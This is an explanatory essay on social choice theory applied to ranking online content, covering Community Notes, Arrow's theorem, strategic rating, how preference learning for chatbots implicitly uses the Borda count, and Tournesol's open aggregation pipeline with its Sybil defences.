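X lets contributors write notes only after their ratings have matched the system's verdicts, and this rule may also reduce the independence that makes crowds useful. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after X introduced the rule in September 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis of disagreement fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note fitted their own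 leanings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people in the minority started to rate as they expected the majority to. But the same figures could mean that raters had begun to judge notes on their merits, which is what X wanted. Elon Musk also took over the company that October, so the rule wasn't the only thing that changed. Controversial topics received relatively fewer notes afterwards, which fits the first explanation better, as we would expect this if people avoided posts on which they might be in the minority.

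Alimohammadi and colleagues propose an alternative to X's method that would give more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after adjusting for their leanings, whether or not they agree with the majority. It predicted held-back ratings better than X's method did. It would protect careful dissenters, but it could also give more weight to people who are consistently wrong.

Readers seem willing to believe a crowd. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 people corrections to false posts, from either experts or Community Notes, and both made people less confident in the falsehoods. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference between the two, and people can also be persuaded by corrections that are wrong.

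### When majority verdicts contradict each other

If quality has a factual part and an evaluative part, a platform could have raters vote on each part separately and accept the majority's answer. Suppose three raters agree that the platform should recommend an article only if it is both accurate and important.

| | Accurate? | Important? | Recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
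| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every rater is consistent, but the majority holds that the article is accurate and important and that the platform shouldn't recommend it. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the *discursive dilemma* and prove that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider rules that meet three conditions:

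- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of judgments, provided each person's own judgments are consistent and complete.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which view.
- **Systematicity.** The rule treats all statements alike, so two statements with the same supporters get the same verdict.

No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. The table shows this for three raters. "It is accurate", "it is important" and "don't recommend it" have two supporters each, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must recommend the article, since it has rejected "don't recommend it". But recommending it implies that the article is accurate, which the group has also rejected.

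A group can avoid contradictory verdicts by giving up one of the requirements. Its members might talk until their views line up along a single spectrum, which makes majority verdicts consistent. The group might instead require more than two-thirds support, which rules out contradictions when there are three statements to judge. In Ana, Ben and Carla's case, though, no statement would pass and the platform would have no verdict. Or the group might appoint someone to settle conflicts, perhaps with a right of appeal.

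The remaining practical option is to vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. Ana, Ben and Carla would then recommend the article. But this can produce odd results if the same people answer every question. For example, if the article must also be clear, and each rater thinks it fails a different one of the three requirements, each requirement still passes by two votes to one. The group then recommends an article that all three raters would have rejected.

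Voting on the reasons for recommending an article suits a platform, because it can put different questions to different people. It could ask a group chosen for reliability whether the article is accurate, and a group that mirrors its users whether it is important. It could also tell the writer of a rejected article which requirement it had failed. List and Pettit warn that people may not agree on what counts as a reason and what as a conclusion. Someone who is sure that an article deserves a recommendation may infer from this that its subject must be important.

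### What experts add, and what they bring with them

Experts are the obvious group to ask about accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right about medical claims 90% of the time and two laypeople are each right 60% of the time. If all three vote independently, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the doctor alone. A majority of 101 such laypeople would be right 98% of the time, but only if they don't share a misconception. The case for experts is therefore strongest on specialised questions where the public tends to make the same mistake, as may happen with questions about insulin.

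Experts' judgments of credibility reflect their priorities as well as their knowledge. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected 147 explanations from science and journalism experts of how they had rated articles' credibility. The scientists stressed accuracy and evidence, while the journalists stressed the publication's reputation. Lay ratings were closer to the journalists' than to the scientists'. A platform that compares its crowd's ratings with experts' will therefore get different results depending on which profession it consults. A rule that rewards reputation also favours established papers over a new local site whose reporting is right.

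Fact-checkers also have to decide which falsehoods matter enough to check. Staff at the French newspaper *Libération*, which checked posts for Facebook, said that fewer than about ten of every 500 links the system flagged deserved a check, according to Nieman Lab.

Even a verdict of "false" depends partly on values. If a checker is 80% sure that a post is false, hiding it is better unless hiding a true post is more than four times as bad as leaving up a false one. The checker can use medical knowledge to arrive at the 80%, but people who agree on that figure can still disagree about whether hiding a true post is twice or ten times as bad. Many parents would accept a high risk of false alarms to avoid missing a true warning about contaminated baby milk.

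### The objection from political equality

*Epistocracy* is political rule by the knowledgeable. One objection is that we often can't tell who is knowledgeable. A university degree, for instance, may be a poor sign of good judgment, and excluding people without one could remove knowledge that a decision needs. Another objection is that people have a right to an equal chance of influence, even if some are less competent.

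The philosopher David Estlund defended a position between these in 2008. He accepted that some people may judge political questions better than others, but argued that nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, so other people could rightly object to being ruled by them. His argument also applies to some extent to fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased.

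Their own data also suggest that selecting raters for competence may improve accuracy only a little. Democrats, people with more political knowledge and people who scored higher on an analytic thinking test each agreed more with the fact-checkers. But a crowd of 26 drawn from any one of these groups wasn't significantly better than a politically balanced crowd, though fewer raters could then be enough. A platform that kept only Democratic raters would save some money, gain little accuracy and give Republicans good reason to reject the result.

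Estlund's objection is weaker when experts answer a narrow question that others can check. A pharmacologist who reports what happens to diabetics without insulin isn't ruling anyone. Users have no right to an equal say in how insulin works, and those who doubt the report can look at the evidence. The objection is stronger when the same pharmacologist decides how many people may see a post, or whether diabetes deserves more attention than housing.

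Even if experts stay within their subject, someone has to decide which questions belong to it. Answering "Is this article harmful to public health?" means weighing the risk to people who believe the article against everyone else's interest in reading and arguing about it, even though the question sounds medical. A platform can give experts a great deal of power just by how it words the questions it asks them.

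## How can conflicting ratings be combined, and what does each rule give up?

Whether a platform asks experts, users or both, it gets many answers to each question and needs an aggregation rule to combine them into a single ranking. When there are two options, such as showing or hiding a note, majority voting is a strong choice. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. But a feed has to order hundreds of items, and majority voting may not produce an order when there are three or more.

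### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose three users rank a story about the council budget, a football report and an article about a new vaccine.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | budget | football | vaccine |
| Emil | football | vaccine | budget |
| Farah | vaccine | budget | football |

Dina and Farah prefer the budget story to the football report. Dina and Emil prefer the football report to the vaccine article. Emil and Farah prefer the vaccine article to the budget story. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle. Whichever article the platform puts on top, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, in the same book as his jury theorem.

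A knockout contest would hide the problem. If the budget story first meets the football report, it wins and then loses to the vaccine article. If the football report first meets the vaccine article, it wins and then loses to the budget story. The article that sits out the first round always wins, so an engineer who sets the order of comparisons also chooses the winner.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the majority preferences of an odd number of voters can't form a circle if the options lie along a single scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If users differed only in how long they like articles to be, the majority would rank the lengths consistently, with the middle user's favourite first. But users also disagree about subject, tone and politics, so a platform can't assume that their preferences fit a single scale.

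### Arrow's theorem

Other rules might do better than majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, asked which rules meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five, two of which Amartya Sen also used in his paradox about private reading. For a feed, the five look like this:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works however users happen to rank the articles.
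- **Social ordering.** The result is a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every user ranks the budget story above the football report, so does the feed.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single user's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of the budget story and the football report depends only on how users rank those two, and not on what they think of the vaccine article.

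Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more articles, no rule meets all five. A simpler case shows why. Take three users without ties in their rankings, and suppose the rule treats all users alike and all articles alike. Because of independence, the only thing that can settle the order of two articles is how the users split over them. The rule must also settle every two-to-one split in the same way, which leaves three possibilities:

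1. The two users prevail. Dina, Emil and Farah's rankings then produce the circle.
2. The one user prevails. The same rankings then produce the circle in reverse.
3. The articles tie. Now suppose the three rankings are budget–football–vaccine, budget–vaccine–football and football–budget–vaccine. Users split two to one over budget and football, and over football and vaccine, so both pairs tie. The budget story and the vaccine article must therefore tie too. But all three users prefer the budget story, so by weak Pareto it must come higher.

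Arrow's own result is stronger, because it covers rules that favour some users or articles, as long as no user is a dictator.

The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Sen and others concluded instead that rankings alone carry too little information. Most social choice theorists today no longer share Riker's pessimism and study what relaxing some of the conditions makes possible. People's judgments can still be combined, but a rule that uses only rankings must lack at least one of the five properties, and some are easier to give up than others.

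Weakening the demand for a proper ranking gains little. Allan Gibbard showed that if ties no longer have to be consistent with one another, the rules that remain give power to a group whose members can each veto any placement. Independence is a better condition to relax. The political theorist Gerry Mackie pointed out that in the American election of 2000, independence would rule out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to judge whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

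Dropping independence opens up many rules, and they disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. An instant runoff drops C, which has the fewest first places, and passes its votes to those voters' next choices, so A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B wins.

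### Ratings in place of rankings

Users can also grade each article, which gives more information than ranking them. Two users may both prefer article A to article B, but one may think B is nearly as good while the other thinks it is terrible. Arrow's framework left this information out. With an odd number of users, ranking articles by their median grade meets all five of his conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that letting voters grade options "changes the nature of voting".

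Even when users grade items, a designer still has to choose a rule for combining the grades. Suppose three groups of users rate three articles from −10 to 10. P is a fierce political column, Q is a long investigation, and R is a weather report.

| | 51% of users | 34% of users | 15% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | −8 |
| Q | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four common rules lead to three different winners:

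| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.73 | 3.93 | 1 | Q | greatest total benefit |
| Median | 9 | 2 | 1 | P | majority rule |
| 20% quantile | 1 | 2 | 1 | Q | broad acceptability |
| Lowest rating | −8 | −1 | 1 | R | priority to the worst off |

The mean follows the utilitarian idea of maximising total benefit, whoever gets it. The 51% prefer P to Q by 7 points, but the 34% prefer Q by 8 and the 15% prefer Q by 7, so Q narrowly wins. Because strong preferences count for more than mild ones, a small group that cares a great deal can outweigh a larger one that cares less. The mean also doesn't protect anyone whose loss is smaller than other people's combined gains.

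The median is the middle rating when all ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. Because 51% of users give P a 9, its median is 9 however the other 49% rate it. This makes the median resistant to extreme ratings, but it also means the rule ignores how strongly the minority objects.

The 20% quantile is the rating a fifth of the way up when ratings are ordered from lowest to highest, so at least 80% of users gave the article that rating or higher. P's 20% quantile is 1, because only 15% of users gave it −8 and the next lowest rating is 1. Q's is 2. Q wins because few people object to it, and the rule ignores the majority's enthusiasm for P. The choice of cut-off is a value judgment too. Q wins with a cut-off between 15% and 49%. Below 15%, the smallest group's objections start to count and R wins. At 50%, the quantile is the median and P wins. Tournesol, the site where volunteers compare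 videos, uses a quantile rule.

Ranking articles by their lowest rating gives priority to whoever likes each one least, much as John Rawls judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. This protects the 15% from P, but one user in a million could push the weather report down the ranking by rating it −10. The rule also favours content that nobody minds over content that many people value. These difficulties come partly from having to choose one winner. A platform filling ten places in a feed could also divide the places among the groups.

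### Do two people's scores mean the same thing?

Suppose the 34% halve all their ratings but feel exactly as before. The mean falls to 3.56 for P and 2.40 for Q, so P now wins. The mean makes sense only if a point stands for the same amount of benefit for everyone. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's had no meaning, so he used only rankings. Sen later proved that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those strengths can also be compared between people.

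Other rules depend on different comparisons between people's ratings. If the 15% add 9 points to every rating, each article's mean rises by 1.35 and the order stays the same. The lowest ratings, however, become 1 for P, 2 for Q and 1 for R, so Q wins under the rule that protects the worst off. That rule requires everyone's scale to start from the same level, while the mean requires everyone's points to be the same size. The quantile rule is also sensitive to scale, because P wins under it if the 51% divide their ratings by three. Even ranking by the median needs some common standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people may differ widely in what they call "good", grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

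A platform could rescale the ratings so that each user's favourite article scores 1 and their least favourite 0. Q then beats P by 0.52 to 0.51, and halving a group's ratings doesn't change the result. But if the platform removes R, the weather report, and rescales again, P beats Q by 0.51 to 0.49, so the order of two articles depends on whether an unrelated third is included. Rescaling also gives the same range to someone who barely cares about any of the articles and someone whom one of them seriously harms.

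We can roughly compare people's feelings, as we do when we give up a seat to someone in pain. Platforms can make ratings easier to compare by giving each grade a meaning, such as "everyone in my city should see this", instead of just a number. The ratings still won't be perfectly comparable, and when scores are close, small differences in how people use the scale change the winner most often under the mean.

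Missing ratings can make an average favour an article that everyone likes less. Suppose harsh raters would give one article a 4 and another a 3, while generous raters would give them 9 and 8. Everyone prefers the first article. But if harsh raters supply 90% of the first article's ratings and 10% of the second's, the averages are 4.5 and 7.5, so the second ranks higher. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral preferences violates weak Pareto in a similar way when those methods ignore the context of people's answers. A platform can reduce the problem by comparing ratings from the same person, or by estimating how harsh each rater is.

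### When it pays to exaggerate

A user who knows how ratings are combined may get a result she prefers by lying. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an item deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. If she rates it honestly, the mean is 5. If she reports 0, the mean drops to 4, which is closer to her real rating. The median is 6 in both cases, so under that rule she gains nothing by lying.

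This protection applies to each item's score separately, but a feed ranks items against each other. Suppose two users rate article A 2 and 8, and article B 6 and 9. If a third user honestly rates A 5 and B 4, the medians are 5 and 6, so B ranks first even though she prefers A. If she instead rates A 10, its median rises to 8 and A ranks first.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no sensible rule avoids this completely. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah states the theorem in his lecture notes using three properties. Applied to choosing the top article in a feed, they are:

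- **Strategyproof.** No user can ever get a top article they like better by misreporting their preferences.
- **Onto.** Every article would come first for some set of preferences.
- **Non-dictatorial.** No single user's favourite always comes first.

With three or more articles, no non-random rule can have all three properties, though any two are easy to achieve together. For example, users have no reason to lie if the platform always ranks its own press release first, or if it always follows the same user's ratings.

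The theorem shows that users can sometimes get a result they prefer by rating dishonestly. It doesn't show that they can do so often, or that they will know when, since that requires some idea of how others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that a platform can rely on users not knowing this. Publishing code and ratings, as X does for Community Notes, lets outsiders check the result but also makes manipulation easier.

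A platform can remove the incentive to lie by drawing a user at random and showing that user's favourite first, although an eccentric will sometimes choose the top story. Majority voting also gives no individual a reason to lie if users' preferences never form cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin show that, in that case, it is the only voting rule that combines this property with weak Pareto, independence, a definite result and equal treatment of voters and options.

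The Borda count is especially easy to manipulate, because a voter can hurt their favourite's rival by ranking it last. When critics raised this, Borda is said to have replied that he meant his scheme only for honest men. In the fifteenth century, Nicholas of Cusa had recommended a similar method for electing Holy Roman Emperors, and he wanted voters to swear an oath and rid themselves of sin first.

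### The Borda count inside a learned score

Many AI systems use the Borda count without anyone having chosen it. Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people say which of two replies they prefer and a model learns to give each reply a score. The same method could learn a quality score for articles. It usually assumes that the chance of someone choosing *a* over *b* depends on the difference between two scores, *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*):

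chance of choosing *a* = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

The formula has no variable for who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that when people differ and the model pools their answers, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count. Here an option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each other option, which gives the same order as Borda's points.

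This happens because the best-fitting scores are those at which each article's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. An article with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking articles by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. The result assumes that there is plenty of data, that the model is flexible, and that every pair of articles is equally likely to be compared. Feeds often fail the last condition because users mostly see what the algorithm already ranks highly.

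In the example with P, Q and R, the 34% rate P and R equally, so half of them count for each:

| | Beats P | Beats Q | Beats R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 51% | 68% | 59.5% |
| Q | 49% | – | 85% | 67% |
| R | 32% | 15% | – | 23.5% |

Q gets the highest learned score, although a majority prefers P to Q and P to R. Without R, P would beat Q by 51 to 49. The 51% could also make P win by falsely claiming to prefer the weather report (R) to the investigation (Q). This would lower Q's average to 41.5%, even though nobody had changed their stated preference between P and Q. Raters who want to influence the model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

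Publishers can exploit the same weakness. Suppose P's author posts a second version that everyone likes slightly less than the first. P now beats Q with 51%, R with 68% and its copy with 100%, for an average of 73%. Q's average is 61%. Conitzer and colleagues call near-identical options *clones* and want rules that clones don't affect. Feeds contain many clones because dozens of outlets rewrite the same story.

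Pooling comparisons also discards information about how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer American students. If including the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each, the mean benefit is 1.2, but four in five comparisons go against it, so the model learns to leave it out. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be a safeguard, since it stops a small group of fanatics from dominating the result.

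Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each reply. They tested this on data in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard model ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is a quantile rule applied to different standards of judgment instead of different people. Developers can also change the hidden voting rule by reweighting the training data. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that this can make the learned ranking respect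 unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

### Why more detail can make a score fit worse

Dong and colleagues examine what happens when the majority's preferences form a cycle and a model has to fit a single score to them. "Representation" in their title means the features the model uses to distinguish items, not the representation of groups of people.

Their three-item example matches Dina, Emil and Farah's rankings, in which each article beats the next with two-thirds of the votes. If the model's only input is whether an article concerns the government, it must give the budget story and the vaccine article the same score, so it predicts an even split between them when the real split is two to one. A second feature, whether the article concerns the human body, lets the model distinguish all three articles, but its scores still cannot match the votes. Under the formula above, a two-to-one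 majority requires a score difference of about 0.69. The budget story must then score 0.69 above football, and football 0.69 above the vaccine article, which puts the budget story 1.39 above the vaccine article. But the vaccine article beats the budget story two to one, so the budget story should score 0.69 below it.

Dong and colleagues prove that a model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts. The first comes from treating different items as the same, and the second from preferences that no single score can fit. Under mild assumptions, their lower bound on the first part shrinks as features become more detailed, while their lower bound on the second grows. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot replies, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

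This result is about prediction and doesn't show that cruder features make a fairer feed. The circle doesn't appear in a crude model because the model can't distinguish the articles. A detailed model fits the circle best by giving all three articles the same score, as if users were indifferent, even though each user has a clear favourite. The platform can't detect this disagreement from either model's scores, so it would need to keep the individual judgments.

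### Choosing the rule openly

Any method of training on many people's judgments combines them somehow, so Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the method deliberately, drawing on social choice theory. They expect this to be fairer, produce more accurate answers to factual questions and win wider acceptance. One of their proposals is to have a jury rank each set of replies, instead of the single person often used now, and to combine the rankings by a stated rule before training begins. Another is to model how different kinds of people would rate a reply, simulate a representative population and combine the simulated ratings. Either would let critics see the rule and argue for a different one, though the second also depends on how well the model predicts the ratings of people who were never asked.

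Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views can't replace moral reasoning. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who set out the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, but the paper builds on that earlier argument.) They distinguish *social aggregation*, which combines different people's judgments, from *moral aggregation*, which combines the different considerations that bear on one decision.

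Their example is a platform deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Protecting children favours removing it, while its historical importance and public-domain status favour leaving it up. If the platform counts the points on each side, leaving it up wins by two to one. If any serious objection is a veto, neither option is acceptable, because removing the photograph suppresses history and leaving it up exposes the child. Choosing between these rules is much like choosing between adding up people's ratings and protecting the worst off, but with principles in place of people.

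The platform could ask a thousand users to vote instead. Each of them would still have to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record, and the platform wouldn't learn how they did it. Baum and Slavkovik therefore say that social aggregation only moves the moral problem elsewhere, often out of sight. This objection to Conitzer and colleagues is weaker than it seems, since they too treat the choice of voters, questions and rule as open. They also suggest using principles as the voters, with people judging how well each reply satisfies each principle. A platform that did this with the photograph could publish the weights it gave to the historical record and the child's dignity, and people who accept the vote could still challenge those weights.

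## How does one open platform turn comparisons into a shared quality score?

Tournesol, the site where volunteers compare videos, publishes its aggregation rule, its code and much of its data, so outsiders can see which judgments go into its scores. A team at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne (EPFL) launched it as a nonprofit to highlight the best content on YouTube, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. Tournesol's open-source software, Solidago, works in six steps. It assigns each account a level of trust, gives the account a vote on each video, estimates each person's scores from their comparisons, puts everyone's scores on a common scale, combines them, and converts the results for display.

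### What Tournesol asks people

Contributors compare two videos and move a slider to show which one Tournesol should recommend more widely, and how strongly they think so. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Tournesol*, ask them to answer as if they were the recommendation algorithm. The answers are judgments about what other people should see, so Tournesol deliberately collects the external preferences that Dworkin wanted to exclude. A site can hardly learn which videos deserve an audience without collecting such judgments, but it puts the same question to a careful science teacher and to a man who only wants to spread his religion.

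*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), the site's founding paper, explains why the site uses comparisons instead of star ratings. The developers worried that people would overuse the ends of a rating scale. Comparisons also avoid the problem that some raters are harsher than others.

By default, contributors answer only whether a video "should be largely recommended", because the developers didn't want to overwhelm newcomers. In 2021 they could also judge nine optional criteria, including reliability, importance, clarity and whether a video encourages better habits. Solidago scores each criterion separately, but Hoang and colleagues expected most contributors to go by a criterion's name without reading its description. The site also collects information about people's degrees and expertise, but the inputs listed in Tournesol's *Pipeline* include neither. If a doctor and a film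 student have equal trust, their judgments of a medical video's reliability therefore count equally.

### Who gets a vote

Someone who opens many fake accounts can outvote real contributors, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Tournesol's main defence is to ask contributors to confirm an email address at a trusted domain. The developers maintain the list of trusted domains by hand and include a domain if it seems unlikely that someone could create many fake accounts there. In 2021 the list included EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders, but not Gmail or personal websites.

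This rule checks whether an account belongs to one real person, and nobody has to show good judgment to pass. Still, it favours people who work or study at universities and large organisations. Hoang and colleagues concede that fake accounts may still get through and that the rule excludes most potential contributors.

Those people can get in through vouching. A contributor who vouches for an account declares that a real person uses it and has no other account on the site, not that she shares that person's opinions. Under the default settings in Tournesol's *Trust propagation*, a verified account starts with a trust of 0.8, and no account can exceed 1. Each contributor passes on 80% of their trust, split between the accounts they vouch for and an imaginary account that counts as five:

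trust passed to each account = 0.8 × voucher's trust / (5 + number of vouches)

A verified user who vouches for one friend gives him 0.64/6, or about 0.11. If she vouches for a second friend, each gets about 0.09. Without the imaginary account, the second vouch would halve what the first friend received, and people would have a reason not to vouch for anyone else.

The rule also limits the damage one dishonest verified user can do. He can vouch for any number of fake accounts, and they can vouch for one another, but each round passes on at most 80% of the trust from the round before. Together, the fakes can therefore hold at most 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + … = 3.2, as much trust as four verified users.

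Solidago raises the votes of the least trusted accounts on each video to a common minimum, because people nobody has vouched for would have no say if votes equalled trust. The total it adds can't exceed two full votes plus 10% of the raters' combined trust. Ten verified users have a combined trust of 8, so if they rate a video, Solidago can add up to 2.8 votes. Four unknown newcomers would then get 0.7 of a vote each, and a hundred would get 0.028 each. A thousand would still share 2.8 votes, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more accounts. The developers chose this limit as a compromise between excluding honest strangers and admitting fake accounts.

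Private ratings count half as much as public ones. Hoang and colleagues allow private ratings because social and political pressure can make some judgments dangerous to publish, but they encourage contributors to rate publicly so that researchers can study the data. The lower weight penalises people who have good reasons for secrecy. A civil servant who privately rates a video about corruption in her ministry has half the influence of someone abroad who can rate it publicly without risk.

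### From comparisons to one person's scores

Solidago next estimates how much each contributor values each video. The formula in the previous section for learning scores from choices, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, uses only which option a person picked. Tournesol's version also uses the position of the slider. Let *r* be 1 when the slider is all the way towards video A, −1 when it is all the way towards B, and 0 in the middle. If A's score exceeds B's by *d*, the code in GitHub's *[solidago] feat* gives the likelihood of each position as

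likelihood of *r* = *d* × e^(*r* × *d*) / (e^*d* − e^(−*d*))

When the two scores are equal, every position is equally likely. As A's lead grows, positions near A's end become more likely. Solidago computes the scores that best explain all of a person's comparisons at once, so it can estimate how she would compare two videos she hasn't compared directly.

On its own, a comparison with the slider halfway towards A suggests a lead of 1.8, and one with the slider 80% of the way suggests a lead of 5. With the slider at the end, a larger lead always fits better, so the best estimate would be infinite. Solidago therefore starts by assuming that scores are probably close to zero, with a standard deviation of 7, which reduces the estimated lead from one such comparison to about 9.9. It also keeps a range of plausible values for each score, so that the score of a video someone has compared only once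 is treated as uncertain.

These scores summarise stated preferences, some of which people give in a hurry. The 2021 version of the site recorded how long contributors took and how they moved the slider, in the hope of identifying carefully considered ratings. The developers connected this with the "volition learning" mentioned earlier.

### A common scale

A person's comparisons show how far apart she puts two videos, but not whether a gap of 4 means as much to her as to someone else. Averages and quantiles both depend on how people's scales compare, as the earlier example with three articles showed. To make scores comparable, Solidago chooses up to 100 of the most active trusted contributors, aligns their scores with one another, and then aligns everyone else's scores with theirs.

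For example, a calibrating user may score two videos 2 and 6, while a newcomer scores them 1 and 2. The calibrating user's gap is four times the newcomer's, so Solidago multiplies the newcomer's scores by 4, which gives 4 and 8, and then subtracts 2 to match the calibrating user's scores. In practice, the software combines many such comparisons and limits how much any one person can affect the result.

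The method treats differences like this one as differences in style. But the newcomer may really think that the videos are almost equally good, in which case Solidago has turned a mild preference into a strong one. The calibrating users, who qualify partly by being unusually active, determine what counts as a large difference, though not which videos other people like.

Solidago then shifts all the scores so that about 15% fall below zero, and adjusts their spread. The next step pulls every video's score towards zero, so a video with few votes starts near the bottom of what contributors have rated and needs support to rise. The developers could instead have put zero in the middle of the scores, which would have given new videos the benefit of the doubt.

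### Adding up the votes

Hoang and colleagues describe the principle behind their original algorithm as "one contributor, one unit force". Each person with a full vote pulls a video's score towards their own rating with a force of 1, however far away that rating is. The algorithm also pulls the score back towards zero, like a spring, with a force of ten times the score. The score settles where these forces balance. The result is a *regularised median*, which behaves like a median when there are many votes and stays close to zero when there are few. As with an ordinary median, people gain little by exaggerating.

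The spring pulls with a force of ten times the score, so one more full vote can change the score by at most 0.1. This prevents anyone from making a video famous alone.

Solidago now uses a 20% quantile. People whose rating is below the video's current score still pull it down with a force of 1, but those whose rating is above it pull it up with a force of only 0.25, so it takes four people above the score to balance one below it.

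In an example with ten raters, all with full votes and no uncertainty, eight give a video +1 and two give it −1. Under the median, the net upward force is 8 − 2 = 6, which balances the spring at a score of 0.6. Under the 20% quantile, the eight supporters pull up with a force of 8 × 0.25 = 2. The two objectors pull down with the same force, so the score is 0.

| In favour | Against | Regularised median | 20% quantile |
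|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.375 |

The developers' tests on GitHub include a similar case, in which 900 votes of +1 and 100 of −1 give a 10% quantile of 0. Each row in the table differs from the one above by more than 0.1 because raters change sides. Adding one new rater, with nobody changing sides, can lower the quantile score by at most 0.1 or raise it by at most 0.025.

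The spring matters less when there are more raters. If 90 of 100 people are in favour, the quantile score is 1, whereas with 9 of 10 in favour it was only 0.125. If 80 of 100 are in favour the score is 0, and if 70 are it is −1. In a large crowd, the rule is therefore close to a pass mark of 80% approval. Real scores are more varied than +1 and −1, so the quantile score changes less abruptly around that mark.

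For display, Solidago converts each score *x* to 100 × *x* / √(1 + *x*²), so that it lies between −100 and 100. A score of 0.125 becomes 12, 1 becomes 71, 3 becomes 95 and 6 becomes 99. The order stays the same, but the best videos look closer together than their original scores would suggest.

### Fake praise and fake criticism

The vote limits and the quantile together protect Tournesol better against attempts to raise a video's score than against attempts to lower it. Suppose ten verified users all give a video +1. Their votes add up to 8, which the quantile rule reduces to an upward force of 2, giving a score of 0.2. An attacker then rates the video −1 from a hundred accounts that nobody has vouched for. These accounts share 2.8 votes, which pull down at full strength, so the score falls to −0.08.

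An attacker who wants to promote a bad video achieves much less. If the ten verified users give it −1, its score is −0.8. A hundred fake accounts that give it +1 have the same 2.8 votes in total, but those votes now pull with a force of only 0.7, so the score rises only to −0.73. Tournesol is therefore hard to use for spreading propaganda but easier to use for hiding a good video that few people have rated. Popular videos are safer. A video with a hundred verified supporters would score 1 both before and after the attack.

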